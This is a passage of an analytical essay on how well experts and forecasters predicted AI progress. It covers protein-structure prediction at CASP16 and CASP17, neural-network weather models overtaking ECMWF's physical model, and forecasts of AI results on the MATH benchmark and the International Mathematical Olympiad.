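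Expert-guided groups took the first three places for RNA. CASP's *RNA Predictions Analysis* ranks the best automatic method, Yang-Server, fourth, with a combined score of 17.6. The winner, Vfold, combined a physics-based method with AlphaFold 3 and scored 26.4. For single proteins, however, Yang-Server had the highest average accuracy of any group, after decades in which people who adjusted their models by hand had usually beaten the servers. Human judgement seems to have helped most where networks had the least data to learn from, as with RNA and antibodies.

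### Drug binding and changing shapes

A drug developer wants to know where a molecule sits in a protein (its pose) and how tightly it binds (its affinity). AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind and its drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs released in May 2024, predicts poses for drugs as well as structures for proteins and RNA. CASP16 tested predictions of both pose and affinity on unpublished data from pharmaceutical companies.

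When the assessors ran AlphaFold 3 as an automatic control after the contest, it predicted poses better than every group that had entered. Its median error was just over 1 ångström. Specialists usually count anything within 2.5 ångströms as a success, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues doubt that this is accurate enough for a chemist choosing the next compound to make. They suggest a limit of 1 ångström, which only about half of the predictions met. A forecaster could therefore call this milestone reached or half-reached in 2024, depending on the threshold.

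The test was also narrow. Of its 228 complexes, 189 involved a single protein, autotaxin, and all of the proteins were well-known drug targets with related complexes already in the public archive. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how well a method would do on unfamiliar proteins.

The teams predicted binding affinity poorly. CASP compared the predicted and measured rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of molecules placed in the right order minus the share placed in the wrong order. Guessing scores 0 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The best result was 0.42, meaning about 71% of pairs were in the right order. Ranking molecules by weight did about as well as some sophisticated methods. Predictions did not improve when the organisers gave the teams the experimental structures, so bad poses cannot have been the main problem.

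Many proteins switch between several shapes as they work. The assessors counted five partial successes among ten CASP16 targets with more than one distinct shape. All five had partial templates, and only one gave a reasonably accurate model of a shape that nobody had seen before. In a separate test, teams had to reproduce the whole range of positions of a flexible link between two domains, and none of the 35 submissions came close to matching both kinds of measurement.

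### How much is recall?

The importance of templates raises the possibility that the systems do well on familiar molecules because they have memorised similar ones. Abriata and Dal Peraro cite two broad studies that found AlphaFold 3 relied largely on memorised examples when predicting how drugs bind.

In a more direct experiment that couteiral describes, researchers altered the protein itself. They took CDK2, which binds the cell's fuel molecule ATP, and replaced every amino acid in the binding pocket with glycine, the smallest one. This removed the side chains that hold ATP in place, but AlphaFold 3 and three similar systems still predicted ATP in exactly the same position. The researchers then filled the pocket with bulky amino acids, and the models still placed ATP there, even though its atoms collided with the protein's.

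This is strong evidence that the systems did not work out the pose from physical forces, but weaker evidence about how they would perform on a new natural protein, since evolution does not produce pockets like these. Recall also does not easily explain some results. In one CASP16 case, AlphaFold 3 placed a drug very accurately although the archive held no similar binding site. AlphaFold 2 is good at predicting whether artificial proteins will fold as their designers intended, although these proteins have no evolutionary relatives. couteiral argues that the networks have learned roughly which structures are stable, which is enough when there are only a few plausible candidates.

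General-purpose models also depend on known examples. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested coding agents on predicting structures from sequences. The agents did reasonably well when they could search databases of sequences and structures, but their accuracy fell sharply when they could not. They were barely better than chance at choosing the best of their own attempts.

A benchmark's average can therefore rise because its questions have become more like the training data. Miao (2026), in *RNA Puzzles*, a talk on another series of blind RNA tests, calls such leakage "a real AI-era risk" and proposes putting targets that resemble known structures in a separate category.

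### IsoDDE and the 2026 round

In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs announced IsoDDE, a drug-design system that succeeds AlphaFold 3. Isomorphic Labs (2026) reports that IsoDDE is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the least familiar cases in Runs N' Poses, a benchmark that groups drug complexes by their similarity to the training data. The blogger Dubach gives the success rates as 50% for IsoDDE and roughly 23% for AlphaFold 3. On 334 unfamiliar antibody complexes, IsoDDE produced 2.3 times as many high-quality predictions as AlphaFold 3. Isomorphic Labs also reports that IsoDDE predicts binding affinity better than every other deep-learning method, including on the CASP16 molecules, and can beat slow physical simulations that need an experimental structure.

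If these results hold up on new targets, the two weakest areas of drug binding in 2024 improved greatly within two years. But the CASP16 test was no longer blind by then, and half of the hardest poses were still wrong. Specialists disagree about the size of the advance. AlQuraishi called it "a major advance, on the scale of an AlphaFold4" in Scientific American's *'An AlphaFold 4'*, while couteiral thinks it is closer to an AlphaFold 3.5.

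They also disagree about the cause, which matters more for forecasting. Isomorphic Labs has kept its methods secret. Diego del Alamo of the drug company Takeda pointed out that Isomorphic had tried to obtain private structures from industry, so outsiders can't tell how much extra data contributed. Gabriele Corso, co-developer of the rival open system Boltz-2, doubts that private data was essential, because his team was finding plenty of improvements using public data. If Corso is right, others should catch up fairly soon. If the gain came from data that competitors can't get, the performance of public systems may stay flat while one company moves ahead.

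CASP17 was an attempt to find out whether the field had stalled. CASP (2026) wrote that the 2024 results "suggest a performance plateau", so it chose categories that put more weight on antibodies, unfamiliar drug complexes and RNA without templates. CASP reports that it registered 269 groups, 74 of them automatic servers, and released 35 RNA targets.

On 30 November 2026, the day the conference opened in Rome, the Xinhua reporters 毛 and 杨 (2026) wrote in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin had come first for single proteins, for complexes overall and for immune complexes. The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction engines in parallel and picks the best of the models they produce. This approach was promising after 2024, when at least one group had a good pose for nearly every drug complex but most individual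 methods failed on many of them. First place is only a ranking, so without the accuracy scores we can't tell whether the plateau has ended.

### Forecasting from the supply of data

Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the most likely reason for the poor RNA results is a lack of known structures to train on. If so, forecasters should be able to predict progress by estimating how fast the number of known RNA structures will grow.

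In many areas of machine learning, error falls as a power of the amount of training data:

error = k ÷ Dᵇ

D is the amount of data, k is a constant, and b measures how quickly the error falls as D grows. Halving the error takes 2^(1/b) times as much data, or 16 times as much if b is 0.25.

The next step is to turn the factor into years. couteiral puts the Protein Data Bank at around 140,000 structures in 2018 and roughly 240,000 in 2026. That is a growth rate of just under 7% a year, or about 12,500 new structures a year. The wait for half the error depends on which of those two rates continues:

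| b | Data needed | Years if growth stays near 7% | Years at 12,500 structures a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 10 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 21 | 58 |
| 0.25 | 16 times | 41 | 288 |

The two kinds of growth are hard to tell apart using the record from 2018 to 2026, but with b at 0.25 the waits they imply differ by almost 250 years. Even the shorter wait is probably too optimistic, since many new entries are near-duplicates of old ones.

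RNA is in a much worse position. The archive released only 116 RNA-only structures in 2024, about 1% of all structures released that year. If it holds 2,000 of them, reaching 16 times that number at 116 a year would take about 260 years.

Drug binding could be different because OpenBind, a British project, aims to measure the structures and binding affinities of 500,000 complexes of proteins and small molecules in five years. Its effect on a forecast depends on how much of the existing data is relevant. If all 240,000 structures in the archive are relevant, OpenBind would triple the supply and, with b at 0.25, cut the error by about a quarter. If only the 20,000 or so that resemble drug complexes are relevant, the supply would grow 26-fold and the error would fall by more than half. In either case, the error would fall by less if the new complexes covered only a few proteins.

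This kind of forecast would have greatly underestimated AlphaFold 2. The archive grew by about a fifth between 2018 and the system's training. With b at 0.25, the formula predicts a 5% fall in error from that growth. The gap between the best score on hard targets and a perfect 100 actually shrank from about 40 points to 13, a fall of two-thirds. Better architecture accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The formula describes how one system improves with more data, and it stops applying when someone invents a better system.

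Training data can also come from other sources. Kryshtafovych and colleagues suggest training RNA models on their own most reliable predictions, as DeepMind did with AlphaFold 2, though a model trained this way risks learning its own errors. Simulations might supply artificial affinity data. A network can also transfer what it learns from one kind of data to another, so the number of structures understates the data available for training.

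Protein language models are the main attempt at such transfer. They learn by guessing hidden amino acids in sequences, which are far more plentiful than structures. Meta's ESM-2 family, released in 2022, ranged from 8 million to 15 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Larger versions predicted structures better, but the gains shrank towards the top of the range. In the 2022 CASP round these models were well behind AlphaFold. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) describes a successor, ESMFold2, that has produced a vast open atlas of predicted proteins, though the atlas's size does not show how accurate it is. Scaling laws for such models usually predict how well they will guess hidden amino acids. Forecasting a structural milestone also requires knowing how far better guessing improves the predicted shapes, which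 can stop getting more accurate while the guessing is still improving.

couteiral doubts that the number of structures is the real bottleneck and blames the field's dependence on evolutionary records, which say little about how a protein binds a drug. On this view, another 100,000 ordinary protein structures would barely help with drug binding, but measurements of closely related drugs on the same protein might. The organisers' view of RNA is compatible with this. Both suggest that forecasters should count the examples that carry the missing information and ignore the size of the whole archive.

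### Hassabis's conditions

Demis Hassabis, who led DeepMind until August 2026, has often said that a scientific problem is suitable for AI when it has a vast space of possible solutions, a clear objective to optimise, and either plenty of data or an accurate simulator. Moult made a related point about protein structure, telling Scientific American that DeepMind had picked a problem where it could show "in a clean way" whether it had succeeded.

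All of the problems in this section involve a vast search, so the first condition does not help to tell them apart. The other two do better:

| Problem | Clear objective? | Data or simulator | Best results in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single proteins | Yes | Large archive, many related sequences | Near the limit set by experimental error |
| Protein complexes | Yes | Roughly a tenth as much data | Median contact score about 0.8 |
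| Drug poses | Yes | Good for familiar proteins | Median error just over 1 ångström |
| Drug affinity | Yes | Much of the data private, accurate simulation slow | Kendall's tau of 0.42 |
| RNA | Yes | Few structures | Acceptable fold for 2 of 17 targets without a template |
| Several shapes | Partly, as experiments may miss some | Few examples, approximate simulation | 5 partial successes in 10 |

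The order of progress roughly fits Hassabis's conditions, which supports them. Someone applying them in 2021 would have expected complexes to improve before RNA, and Snodin's worry about data implied the same. But the conditions don't specify how much data is "plenty", so it is easy to decide afterwards that the problems AI solved had enough. couteiral reports that Hassabis himself does not think a lack of data is holding the field back.

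The conditions are much less useful for predicting when a problem will be solved. Protein structure prediction had a clear objective from 1994. OpenFold later needed only 10,000 structures to match its full performance, and the archive had passed that number long before 2020. The problem therefore met the conditions for many years before anyone solved it. Affinity prediction still only partly met them when Isomorphic Labs reported its advance in 2026. A funder could reasonably use the conditions to choose between RNA and protein complexes, but to guess the year each would be solved, they would have to look at who was working on it and with what methods.

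## Weather prediction and the experts who expected slower progress

Like protein structure prediction, weather forecasting has a huge public archive and a clear way to measure error. But in 2018 the established method already worked well. A neural network had to beat physical models that meteorologists had been improving for almost seventy years. Several specialists explained in print why this would be difficult, but networks did it about four years later.

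### Physical models and their slow progress

Numerical weather prediction starts with millions of daily observations from satellites, weather stations, balloons and aircraft. These leave most of the atmosphere unmeasured, so data assimilation combines them with the previous forecast to estimate temperature, wind, pressure and humidity in every cell of a three-dimensional grid. A computer then applies the equations for the motion of air and heat to calculate the state of each cell a short time later, and repeats this until it reaches the day being forecast. It uses approximate formulas for clouds and other processes smaller than a cell. Because small errors in the starting state grow quickly, forecasting centres also run an ensemble of forecasts, typically about 50, from slightly different starting states and use their spread to judge how uncertain the forecast is.

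In 1922 Lewis Fry Richardson needed six weeks to calculate a six-hour forecast by hand. The first computer forecasts, in the 1950s, took 24 hours to predict one variable a day ahead on a 700-kilometre grid, according to *End-to-end data-driven weather prediction*. By 2020 the leading model, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), covered the globe on a 10-kilometre grid. *WeatherBench* (Rasp, Dueben and colleagues, 2020) reports that this model took about an hour on 11,664 processor cores to forecast ten days.

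Forecasts for three to ten days ahead had been improving by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast was as accurate as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier. The gains came from better observations, better data assimilation and finer grids, with few sudden advances.

### What the specialists wrote

In *Challenges and design choices for global weather and climate models*, Dueben and Bauer (2018) of ECMWF asked whether neural networks could compete with such models. They trained small networks on hourly maps of the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about 5.5 kilometres up, because variations in this height show the large-scale weather pattern. Their grid had only 1,860 points, 6 degrees apart. The best network was more accurate than assuming the weather would stay the same, and for a short time it also beat a very coarse physical model.

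They thought a model that could rival a physical one would need at least as many variables, and would have to represent long chains of events, such as tropical storms that shift the jet stream. Their results got much worse with time steps longer than an hour, and they expected finer grids to need even shorter steps, for which the standard archives had too little data. Adding temperature as a second variable did not help. They expected the search for a good design to require many computationally demanding trials. They concluded that it would be "difficult for these models to compete" with conventional ones in forecasts more than a few days ahead.

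In *Can deep learning beat numerical weather prediction?*, Schultz, Betancourt and colleagues (2021) asked whether neural networks could replace the whole forecasting process, from raw observations to finished forecast. They found it "not inconceivable" that physical models would one day become obsolete, but only after "a number of fundamental breakthroughs". Extreme events were too rare to learn from. Any one place in Germany, for example, has fewer than ten episodes of very heavy rain in a decade. Networks also had no built-in constraint to conserve mass and energy. Methods for estimating uncertainty were immature, and the field had hardly any shared benchmarks apart from WeatherBench. Researchers had partial solutions to many of these problems, but no system that handled them all.

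Neither paper gave a date or a probability, and "difficult" is compatible with success in 2022 or in 2050. Schultz and colleagues wrote that nobody could yet say whether networks would replace most physical systems. *Machine learning for weather and climate predictions*, a set of lecture slides from 2020, did name a period. Its question was what machine learning in weather prediction would look like in ten years, and one of the possible answers was "no long-term effect".

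### From a toy model to daily forecasts

In October 2021 the atmospheric scientist Dale Durran gave a talk titled *Can deep learning replace current numerical weather prediction models?* He described a network that forecast six variables on a grid of about 1.4 degrees. Two much more ambitious systems appeared in February 2022.

*Forecasting Global Weather with Graph Neural Networks* (Keisler, 2022) describes a network that predicts how six weather variables will change over six hours at 13 heights on a 1-degree grid, which amounts to about five million numbers. The network then uses its own output to predict the next six hours. It generally beat the 2020 version of the American physical model and was generally slightly less accurate than ECMWF's. The forecasts were for past weather, and the starting data could include observations from up to 12 hours after the forecast's start time. Keisler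 corrected approximately for this advantage.

The other system, FourCastNet, came from a team led by the chip company NVIDIA and used a grid spacing of a quarter of a degree, or about 30 kilometres. Pathak, Subramanian and colleagues (*FourCastNet*, 2022) found its forecasts comparable to those of ECMWF's model up to three days ahead and slightly worse up to a week ahead. It produced a week-long forecast in under two seconds.

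Neural networks overtook the physical model later that year. Pangu-Weather, from the Chinese company Huawei, predicted the height of the 500-hectopascal surface five days ahead with about 11% less error than ECMWF's model. *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepMind's model of the same name, which predicts hundreds of variables over ten days in under a minute. The model was more accurate than ECMWF's main forecast on about 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time.

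| Date | System | Grid spacing | Lead time | Compared with ECMWF's physical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | Dueben and Bauer's network | 6° | 5 days | Competitive only with a very coarse version |
| February 2022 | Keisler's network | 1° | About 6 days | Slightly behind |
| February 2022 | FourCastNet | 0.25° | 7 days | Level for 3 days, then slightly behind |
| November 2022 | Pangu-Weather | 0.25° | 7 days | About 11% less error in pressure height at 5 days |
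| December 2022 | GraphCast | 0.25° | 10 days | Better on about 90% of measures |
| December 2024 | GenCast (ensemble) | 0.25° | 15 days | Better than the physical ensemble on about 97% of measures |
| February 2025 | AIFS, in operation | 31 km | 15 days | 5–15% less error on most variables |

The usual measure of error in these comparisons is the root mean square error:

RMSE = √(average of (forecast − actual)²)

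The average weights each grid point by the area it covers. This score can favour a blurred forecast. Suppose a storm will lower the pressure surface by 20 metres over one of two towns, and each town is equally likely. A forecast that picks one town is right half the time and otherwise 20 metres out at both, so its average squared error is 200. A forecast of a 10-metre drop at both towns always has a squared error of 100, although it never predicts the actual storm. Networks trained to minimise squared error learn to blur in this way, and this may explain part of their early lead.

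This objection largely doesn't apply to GenCast, another DeepMind system, because it produces an ensemble of sharp forecasts. DeepMind compared it with ECMWF's ensemble using scores that reward accurate probabilities.

ECMWF began running its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) alongside the physical model on 25 February 2025, and added an ensemble version that July. At the launch, ECMWF (2025) reported that AIFS was up to 20% better than the physical model on some measures and used about 1,000 times less energy per forecast. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, published in 2026, reports that AIFS's errors were 5 to 15% smaller than the physical model's for most variables, even though the physical model had just made its largest improvement in over a decade. In May 2026 ECMWF released a second version of AIFS that also beat the physical model at forecasting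 waves and snow cover.

### How many years of progress?

In the WeatherBench tests, the error of ECMWF's model in predicting the height of the pressure surface grew from about 16 metres at three days to 34 metres at five, or 9 metres a day. Pangu-Weather's error at five days was about 30 metres, a gain of roughly 0.4 days of lead time. At the old rate of one day per decade, that gain would have taken about four years.

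ECMWF says AIFS improves rain forecasts by up to one day. If rain forecasts had been improving at the usual rate, that would be as much as ten years of progress, just enough for what AI Impacts calls a moderate discontinuity. AlphaFold 2 could show a bigger jump partly because protein prediction had stagnated for so long.

Energy efficiency improved more than accuracy did. If the energy needed for a forecast had been halving every two years, a thousandfold reduction would represent 20 years of progress. This saving was the main reason forecasting centres were interested, and anyone who tracked only accuracy would have missed it.

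### Why the obstacles gave way

Networks learned mostly from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. It combines decades of observations with a physical model to produce complete hourly maps of the atmosphere. WeatherBench had raised the concern that even this was too little. Forty years of hourly data make about 350,000 maps, but if the weather changes only once a day, they contain about 15,000 independent examples.

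Keisler's network had 6.7 million adjustable parameters and showed no sign of memorising its training data. Keisler suggests that a dense grid and short steps simplify the task, because the network only has to learn how neighbouring parts of the atmosphere affect one another over a few hours. The same network handles every part of the globe, so a single map contains thousands of local examples. This explanation is plausible but not well tested, because Keisler chose the design through many small experiments and did not isolate the effect of each choice.

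The results also contradicted two of Dueben and Bauer's more specific expectations. On a much finer grid than theirs, Keisler found that six-hour steps worked better than three-hour ones, so the lack of data for very short steps did not matter. Adding a second variable had not helped the small networks of 2018, but Keisler thought that modelling far more variables and grid points partly explained the improvement. These results justified Schultz and colleagues' earlier complaint that sceptics were judging all of deep learning by experiments with very simple networks.

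Trials were also cheap, and researchers could try a design, check its score against past weather and try another within days, without access to a forecasting centre's supercomputer. Keisler trained the final model in five and a half days on one graphics chip for about $370. Training FourCastNet took roughly as much energy as a single ten-day ensemble forecast with ECMWF's physical model. In a second paper on FourCastNet, Kurth, Subramanian and colleagues (2022) cut the training time to 67 minutes by using 3,072 chips.

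Leaving out the laws of physics mattered less than expected over these periods. Keisler's model had no conservation laws built in, but its forecasts remained stable for about six days before hexagonal patterns began to appear. Uncertainty became easier to estimate because a network can produce a large ensemble cheaply, although early systems still needed work to make the ensemble members realistic.

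### What remains difficult

AIFS predicts the tracks of tropical cyclones substantially better than the physical model, but it tends to underestimate their intensity. Its grid is also coarser than the physical model's, which is now 9 kilometres, and ECMWF still considers the physical model indispensable for fine detail. Olivetti and Messori (2024), in *Advances and prospects of deep learning*, warn that neural networks have limited ability to extrapolate to conditions at or beyond the edge of their training data. Record-breaking weather involves such conditions, and because it is rare, the problem is also hard to measure.

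Neural networks still depend on physical models. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) notes that most need a physical model's estimates for training and as the starting point of each forecast. When ECMWF upgraded its physical model in 2026, it had to adapt AIFS to the new starting data. ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* reports that the new version lost some skill, most of all in the Arctic, though its temperature forecasts there were still generally better than the physical model's.

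Schultz and colleagues had asked about replacing the whole process, including assimilation, but AIFS has replaced only the middle of it. ECMWF is working on the rest. In *Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction* (2026), Ewan Pinnington presents an effort to forecast directly from observations. The experts of 2021 therefore look too pessimistic if the milestone is a better ten-day forecast, but much less so if it is a system that needs no physical model.

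Forecasting next week's weather well is poor evidence that a network could project climate. It can forecast weather by recognising how familiar patterns develop over two weeks, but a climate projection has to describe conditions with no precedent in the archive. Dueben and Bauer gave the example of an Arctic without summer ice.

### The warning from WeatherBench

WeatherBench put the data, the scoring rule and the results of several simple methods online in February 2020. Its first neural network predicted the height of a pressure surface five days ahead with an error of 77 metres, barely better than the 83 metres from assuming average weather for the time of year. ECMWF's model had an error of 34 metres.

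Six months later, Rasp and Thuerey (2020) cut the network error to 51 metres in *Data-driven medium-range weather prediction with a Resnet pretrained on climate simulations*. A straight line through the two results reaches ECMWF's level in December 2020, almost two years before networks actually reached it. The first network was a deliberately simple baseline, so some of the improvement was easy to make.

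Rasp and Thuerey made the opposite mistake. Stephan Rasp had led the creation of WeatherBench, and probably few people knew the benchmark better. He and Thuerey had the record score, and their tests showed that finer data and larger networks both improved it, though the gains from size were levelling off. Yet they wrote that the gap to the best physical models was "unlikely to be closed with a purely data-driven approach", reasoning that there was too little training data at the 10-kilometre resolution of those models.

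WeatherBench compared forecasts on a grid of 5.6 degrees, so a network could win without a 10-kilometre grid. Its developers had found that using a finer grid for the comparison changed the scores by less than 1%. A forecaster who read the scoring rules closely could have seen that the target was easier than matching a physical model in every detail. Together with the rapid early gains, that would have justified a substantial probability of success within a few years.

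Such a forecaster would have had 27 months' notice, from August 2020 until Pangu-Weather appeared in November 2022. Someone who waited until networks were nearly level would have had nine months. Weather services then had another 27 months before ECMWF put its own network into operation. The benchmark gave no comparable warning about storms or uncertainty, because the original test left out extreme events and probabilistic forecasts.

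## Mathematics competitions and the forecasts of an olympiad gold medal

Neither the weather specialists nor AlQuraishi attached probabilities to what they expected, so it is hard to say how wrong they were, but forecasters of competition mathematics did. From 2021 onwards, paid forecasters, AI researchers and amateur traders made numerical forecasts of AI scores on MATH, a benchmark of school contest problems, and of an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Nearly all of the early numbers were too low.

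The IMO is a yearly contest for school students. On each of two days, contestants have four and a half hours to write full proofs for three problems. Each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42. MATH is much easier. A program only has to give the right final answer, and a strong student can do a typical problem in about a minute.

### The MATH contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose group had released MATH, commissioned a forecasting contest on the platform Hypermind. Participants had to give a full probability distribution for the best score that any AI system would have reached on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The benchmarks were MATH; MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from high-school to professional level; a test of recognising actions in videos; and a test of whether image classifiers can withstand deliberately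 misleading changes to a picture.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Image robustness | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. The best MATH score in 2021 was 6.9%. The forecasters expected it to rise by about 6 points, but it rose by 43, to about 50%. They had predicted 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025, so the result came almost three years early. Steinhardt had considered even their forecast surprisingly fast. In the abstract of the talk *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, Steinhardt (2022) wrote that progress had been much faster than predicted.

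Lack of effort may explain the forecasters' error, since the prize money came to about $20 per person per question. Hypermind's interface also limited how wide a distribution could be. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 to predict the 2026 MATH score without that limit. The group gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3% by then. Another experienced forecaster, Eli Lifland, thought the 2022 result would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even with a better interface.

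The miss was so large partly because Google published Minerva, the record-breaking system, on the day the forecasts resolved. Until then the best score was about 7%, so if Google had waited a day, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. But the forecast for June 2023 was also far too low, at 21% compared with an actual best score of 69.6%.

### The second year

Steinhardt registered his forecasts in July 2022, just after Minerva. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result a year later was at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result, 86.4%, at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's participants had an extra month of information, yet the MMLU result was far outside the range they gave. In July, when their median was 72.5%, Steinhardt had warned that merely combining two published methods should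 give about 74%.

Steinhardt had also listed the improvements he expected to raise scores on MATH, including larger models, better training and better use of step-by-step reasoning, and most of these did contribute. He roughly estimated that 8 of the roughly 18 points gained came from training a model on its own correct worked solutions, and that most of the rest came from GPT-4 being larger and better trained than Minerva. He had forgotten that new models would also train on more data. Listing known improvements and guessing the size of each worked fairly well for a forecast one year ahead, but the evidence is limited to two results from one forecaster, who assessed his own forecasts.

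### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 89 superforecasters and 80 domain experts. Participants forecast global risks and nearer-term events, then tried to persuade one another where they disagreed. The questions included the same two benchmarks, a third called QuALITY, which tests the understanding of long passages, and the year in which AI would win an olympiad gold. The Forecasting Research Institute later published the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened:

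| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score reached | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score reached | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' forecasts were more accurate than the other group's on every row, but they too thought each outcome unlikely. On the gold medal, the experts' Brier score was 0.84 and the other group's was 0.95, both very poor. The ratio of the probabilities shows the difference better, since the experts thought a gold medal almost four times as likely as the other group did.

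The four outcomes were not independent, since better language models made all of them more likely. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' about 1 in 500.

The superforecasters' initial forecasts were even lower. Their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, and an AI system passed that level a year early. They raised their forecasts after seeing Minerva, but evidently not by enough. The experts were more accurate on AI, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 resolved questions.

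### Christiano's bet with Yudkowsky

When Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a disagreement they could test, Christiano first thought that an AI was well over five years from winning an olympiad gold. He raised his estimate of the probability after looking up past problems and medal thresholds. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at an olympiad from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Metaculus users had also put the chance at about 8% in late 2021, with a median date of 2039.

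He gave an AI only a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem on a paper. A gold seemed easier because contestants can often win one by solving four or five of the six problems, and some kinds of problem suit machines. For example, a program can solve many geometry problems by turning them into algebra. A former olympiad medallist who had served on the jury of a similar contest argued in the comments that a specialised program might have scored 35 points on the 2015 paper without being able to attempt the last problem, which was in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

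The stake was "1 bit of epistemic credit". Yudkowsky's probability of a gold was twice Christiano's, so an observer who had trusted them equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano if it happened. If it did not, the observer should favour Christiano by 92 to 84, about an eighth of a bit. Christiano said in advance that a gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a very abrupt transition from 30% to 50%. But he did not think the bet tested trend extrapolation, because there was almost no trend to extrapolate.

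Yudkowsky gave an olympiad gold medal a 16% chance and Christiano gave it 8%, for Brier scores of 0.71 and 0.85. A forecast of 50% would have scored better, at 0.25.

Some people did expect an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a bet made at even odds in 2023. It argues that a language model could suggest what to try next, a search procedure could build on those suggestions, and a proof checker could identify which attempts had worked, so the system could improve by practising on its own.

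### The silver medal and the market

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (July 2024) reported that two of the company's systems had solved four of that year's six problems, scoring 28 points when gold required 29. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds, and AlphaProof solved two problems in algebra and one in number theory. AlphaProof had learned by trying to prove a huge number of statements in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and it kept training during the contest on variations of the actual problems.

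In a LessWrong discussion of the same title (2024), commenters objected to counting this result as a human-level silver because people had translated the problems into Lean by hand and some solutions had taken up to three days. The translation matters less than it may seem, since AlphaProof still had to find the answers as well as prove them. But because the bet included the contest's time limit, Yudkowsky would not have won it even with another point.

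Manifold, a site where people trade play money on future events, opened a market on the bet in 2022. An early trader pushed the price down from 58% to 40%. A premature news story about the silver medal raised it by about 20 points, and the official announcement raised it by about 30. The price was 69% during the LessWrong discussion and, according to comments on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, reached 82–85% around January 2025.

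The market price then fell. Public models did poorly on the American national olympiad that spring, and even the best score Google reported, from an unreleased model, was 49%. Shortly before the IMO the market was at 45–50%. No company had said it was taking part, and the price dropped to about 26% in the last days. A forecast of 85% would have earned a Brier score of 0.02, while one of 26% scored 0.55, so the forecast became far worse despite six months of extra information.

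On Metaculus, the median date for a gold moved about three years earlier after Minerva, and at some point after the silver it stood at July 2026. In Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal*, the middle half of the distribution ran from March 2025 to October 2028. The question requires an open-source system, so these dates include time for somebody to publish one.

### July 2025

OpenAI announced a gold-level score on 19 July 2025, right after the closing ceremony, and Google DeepMind followed two days later. Both companies' systems solved five of the six problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. In a statement reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, OpenAI said its model worked in two four-and-a-half-hour sessions, read the official problems and had no tools or internet access. The company also said it had not built the model specifically for the olympiad,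 which *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* calls the most impressive part of the result.

The threshold for gold was 35 points, the value of five perfect solutions. One point fewer would have meant silver, so it mattered who graded the proofs. The olympiad's coordinators graded Google's, but former medallists recruited by OpenAI graded OpenAI's. Both companies published their proofs, so other mathematicians could at least check them for mistakes.

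A published proof doesn't show how many attempts a company made. A system with a 3% chance of gold on each run would have a 95% chance of at least one gold in a hundred runs. Christiano had anticipated this problem in the rules he posted on the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The rules allowed a system to write many candidate proofs and choose one itself, but didn't allow a company to run a hundred systems and report the best. He would accept a company's own marking if it looked defensible, and if the attempt came within a week, he would give the company the benefit of the doubt about adjusting the system afterwards. These rules relied on some trust. Christiano conceded, and the market resolved to yes.

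Christiano's 4% forecast about the hardest problem fared better. In 2025, both companies failed to solve the last problem, which was in combinatorics. AlphaProof had solved the last problem in 2024, but that one was in algebra, and under his definition the hardest problem that year was the third, which AlphaProof did not solve.

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the golds revealed little about AI progress, because the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI had already solved and the sixth was far harder than any of those. The forecaster TheBayesian partly agrees in *TheBayesian's Shortform* (2025), finding Google's gold not very surprising because its 2024 systems might have won gold on the 2025 paper. But TheBayesian was surprised that a general reasoning model from OpenAI won gold, since Google's best public model had scored only about 31% on the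 same problems.

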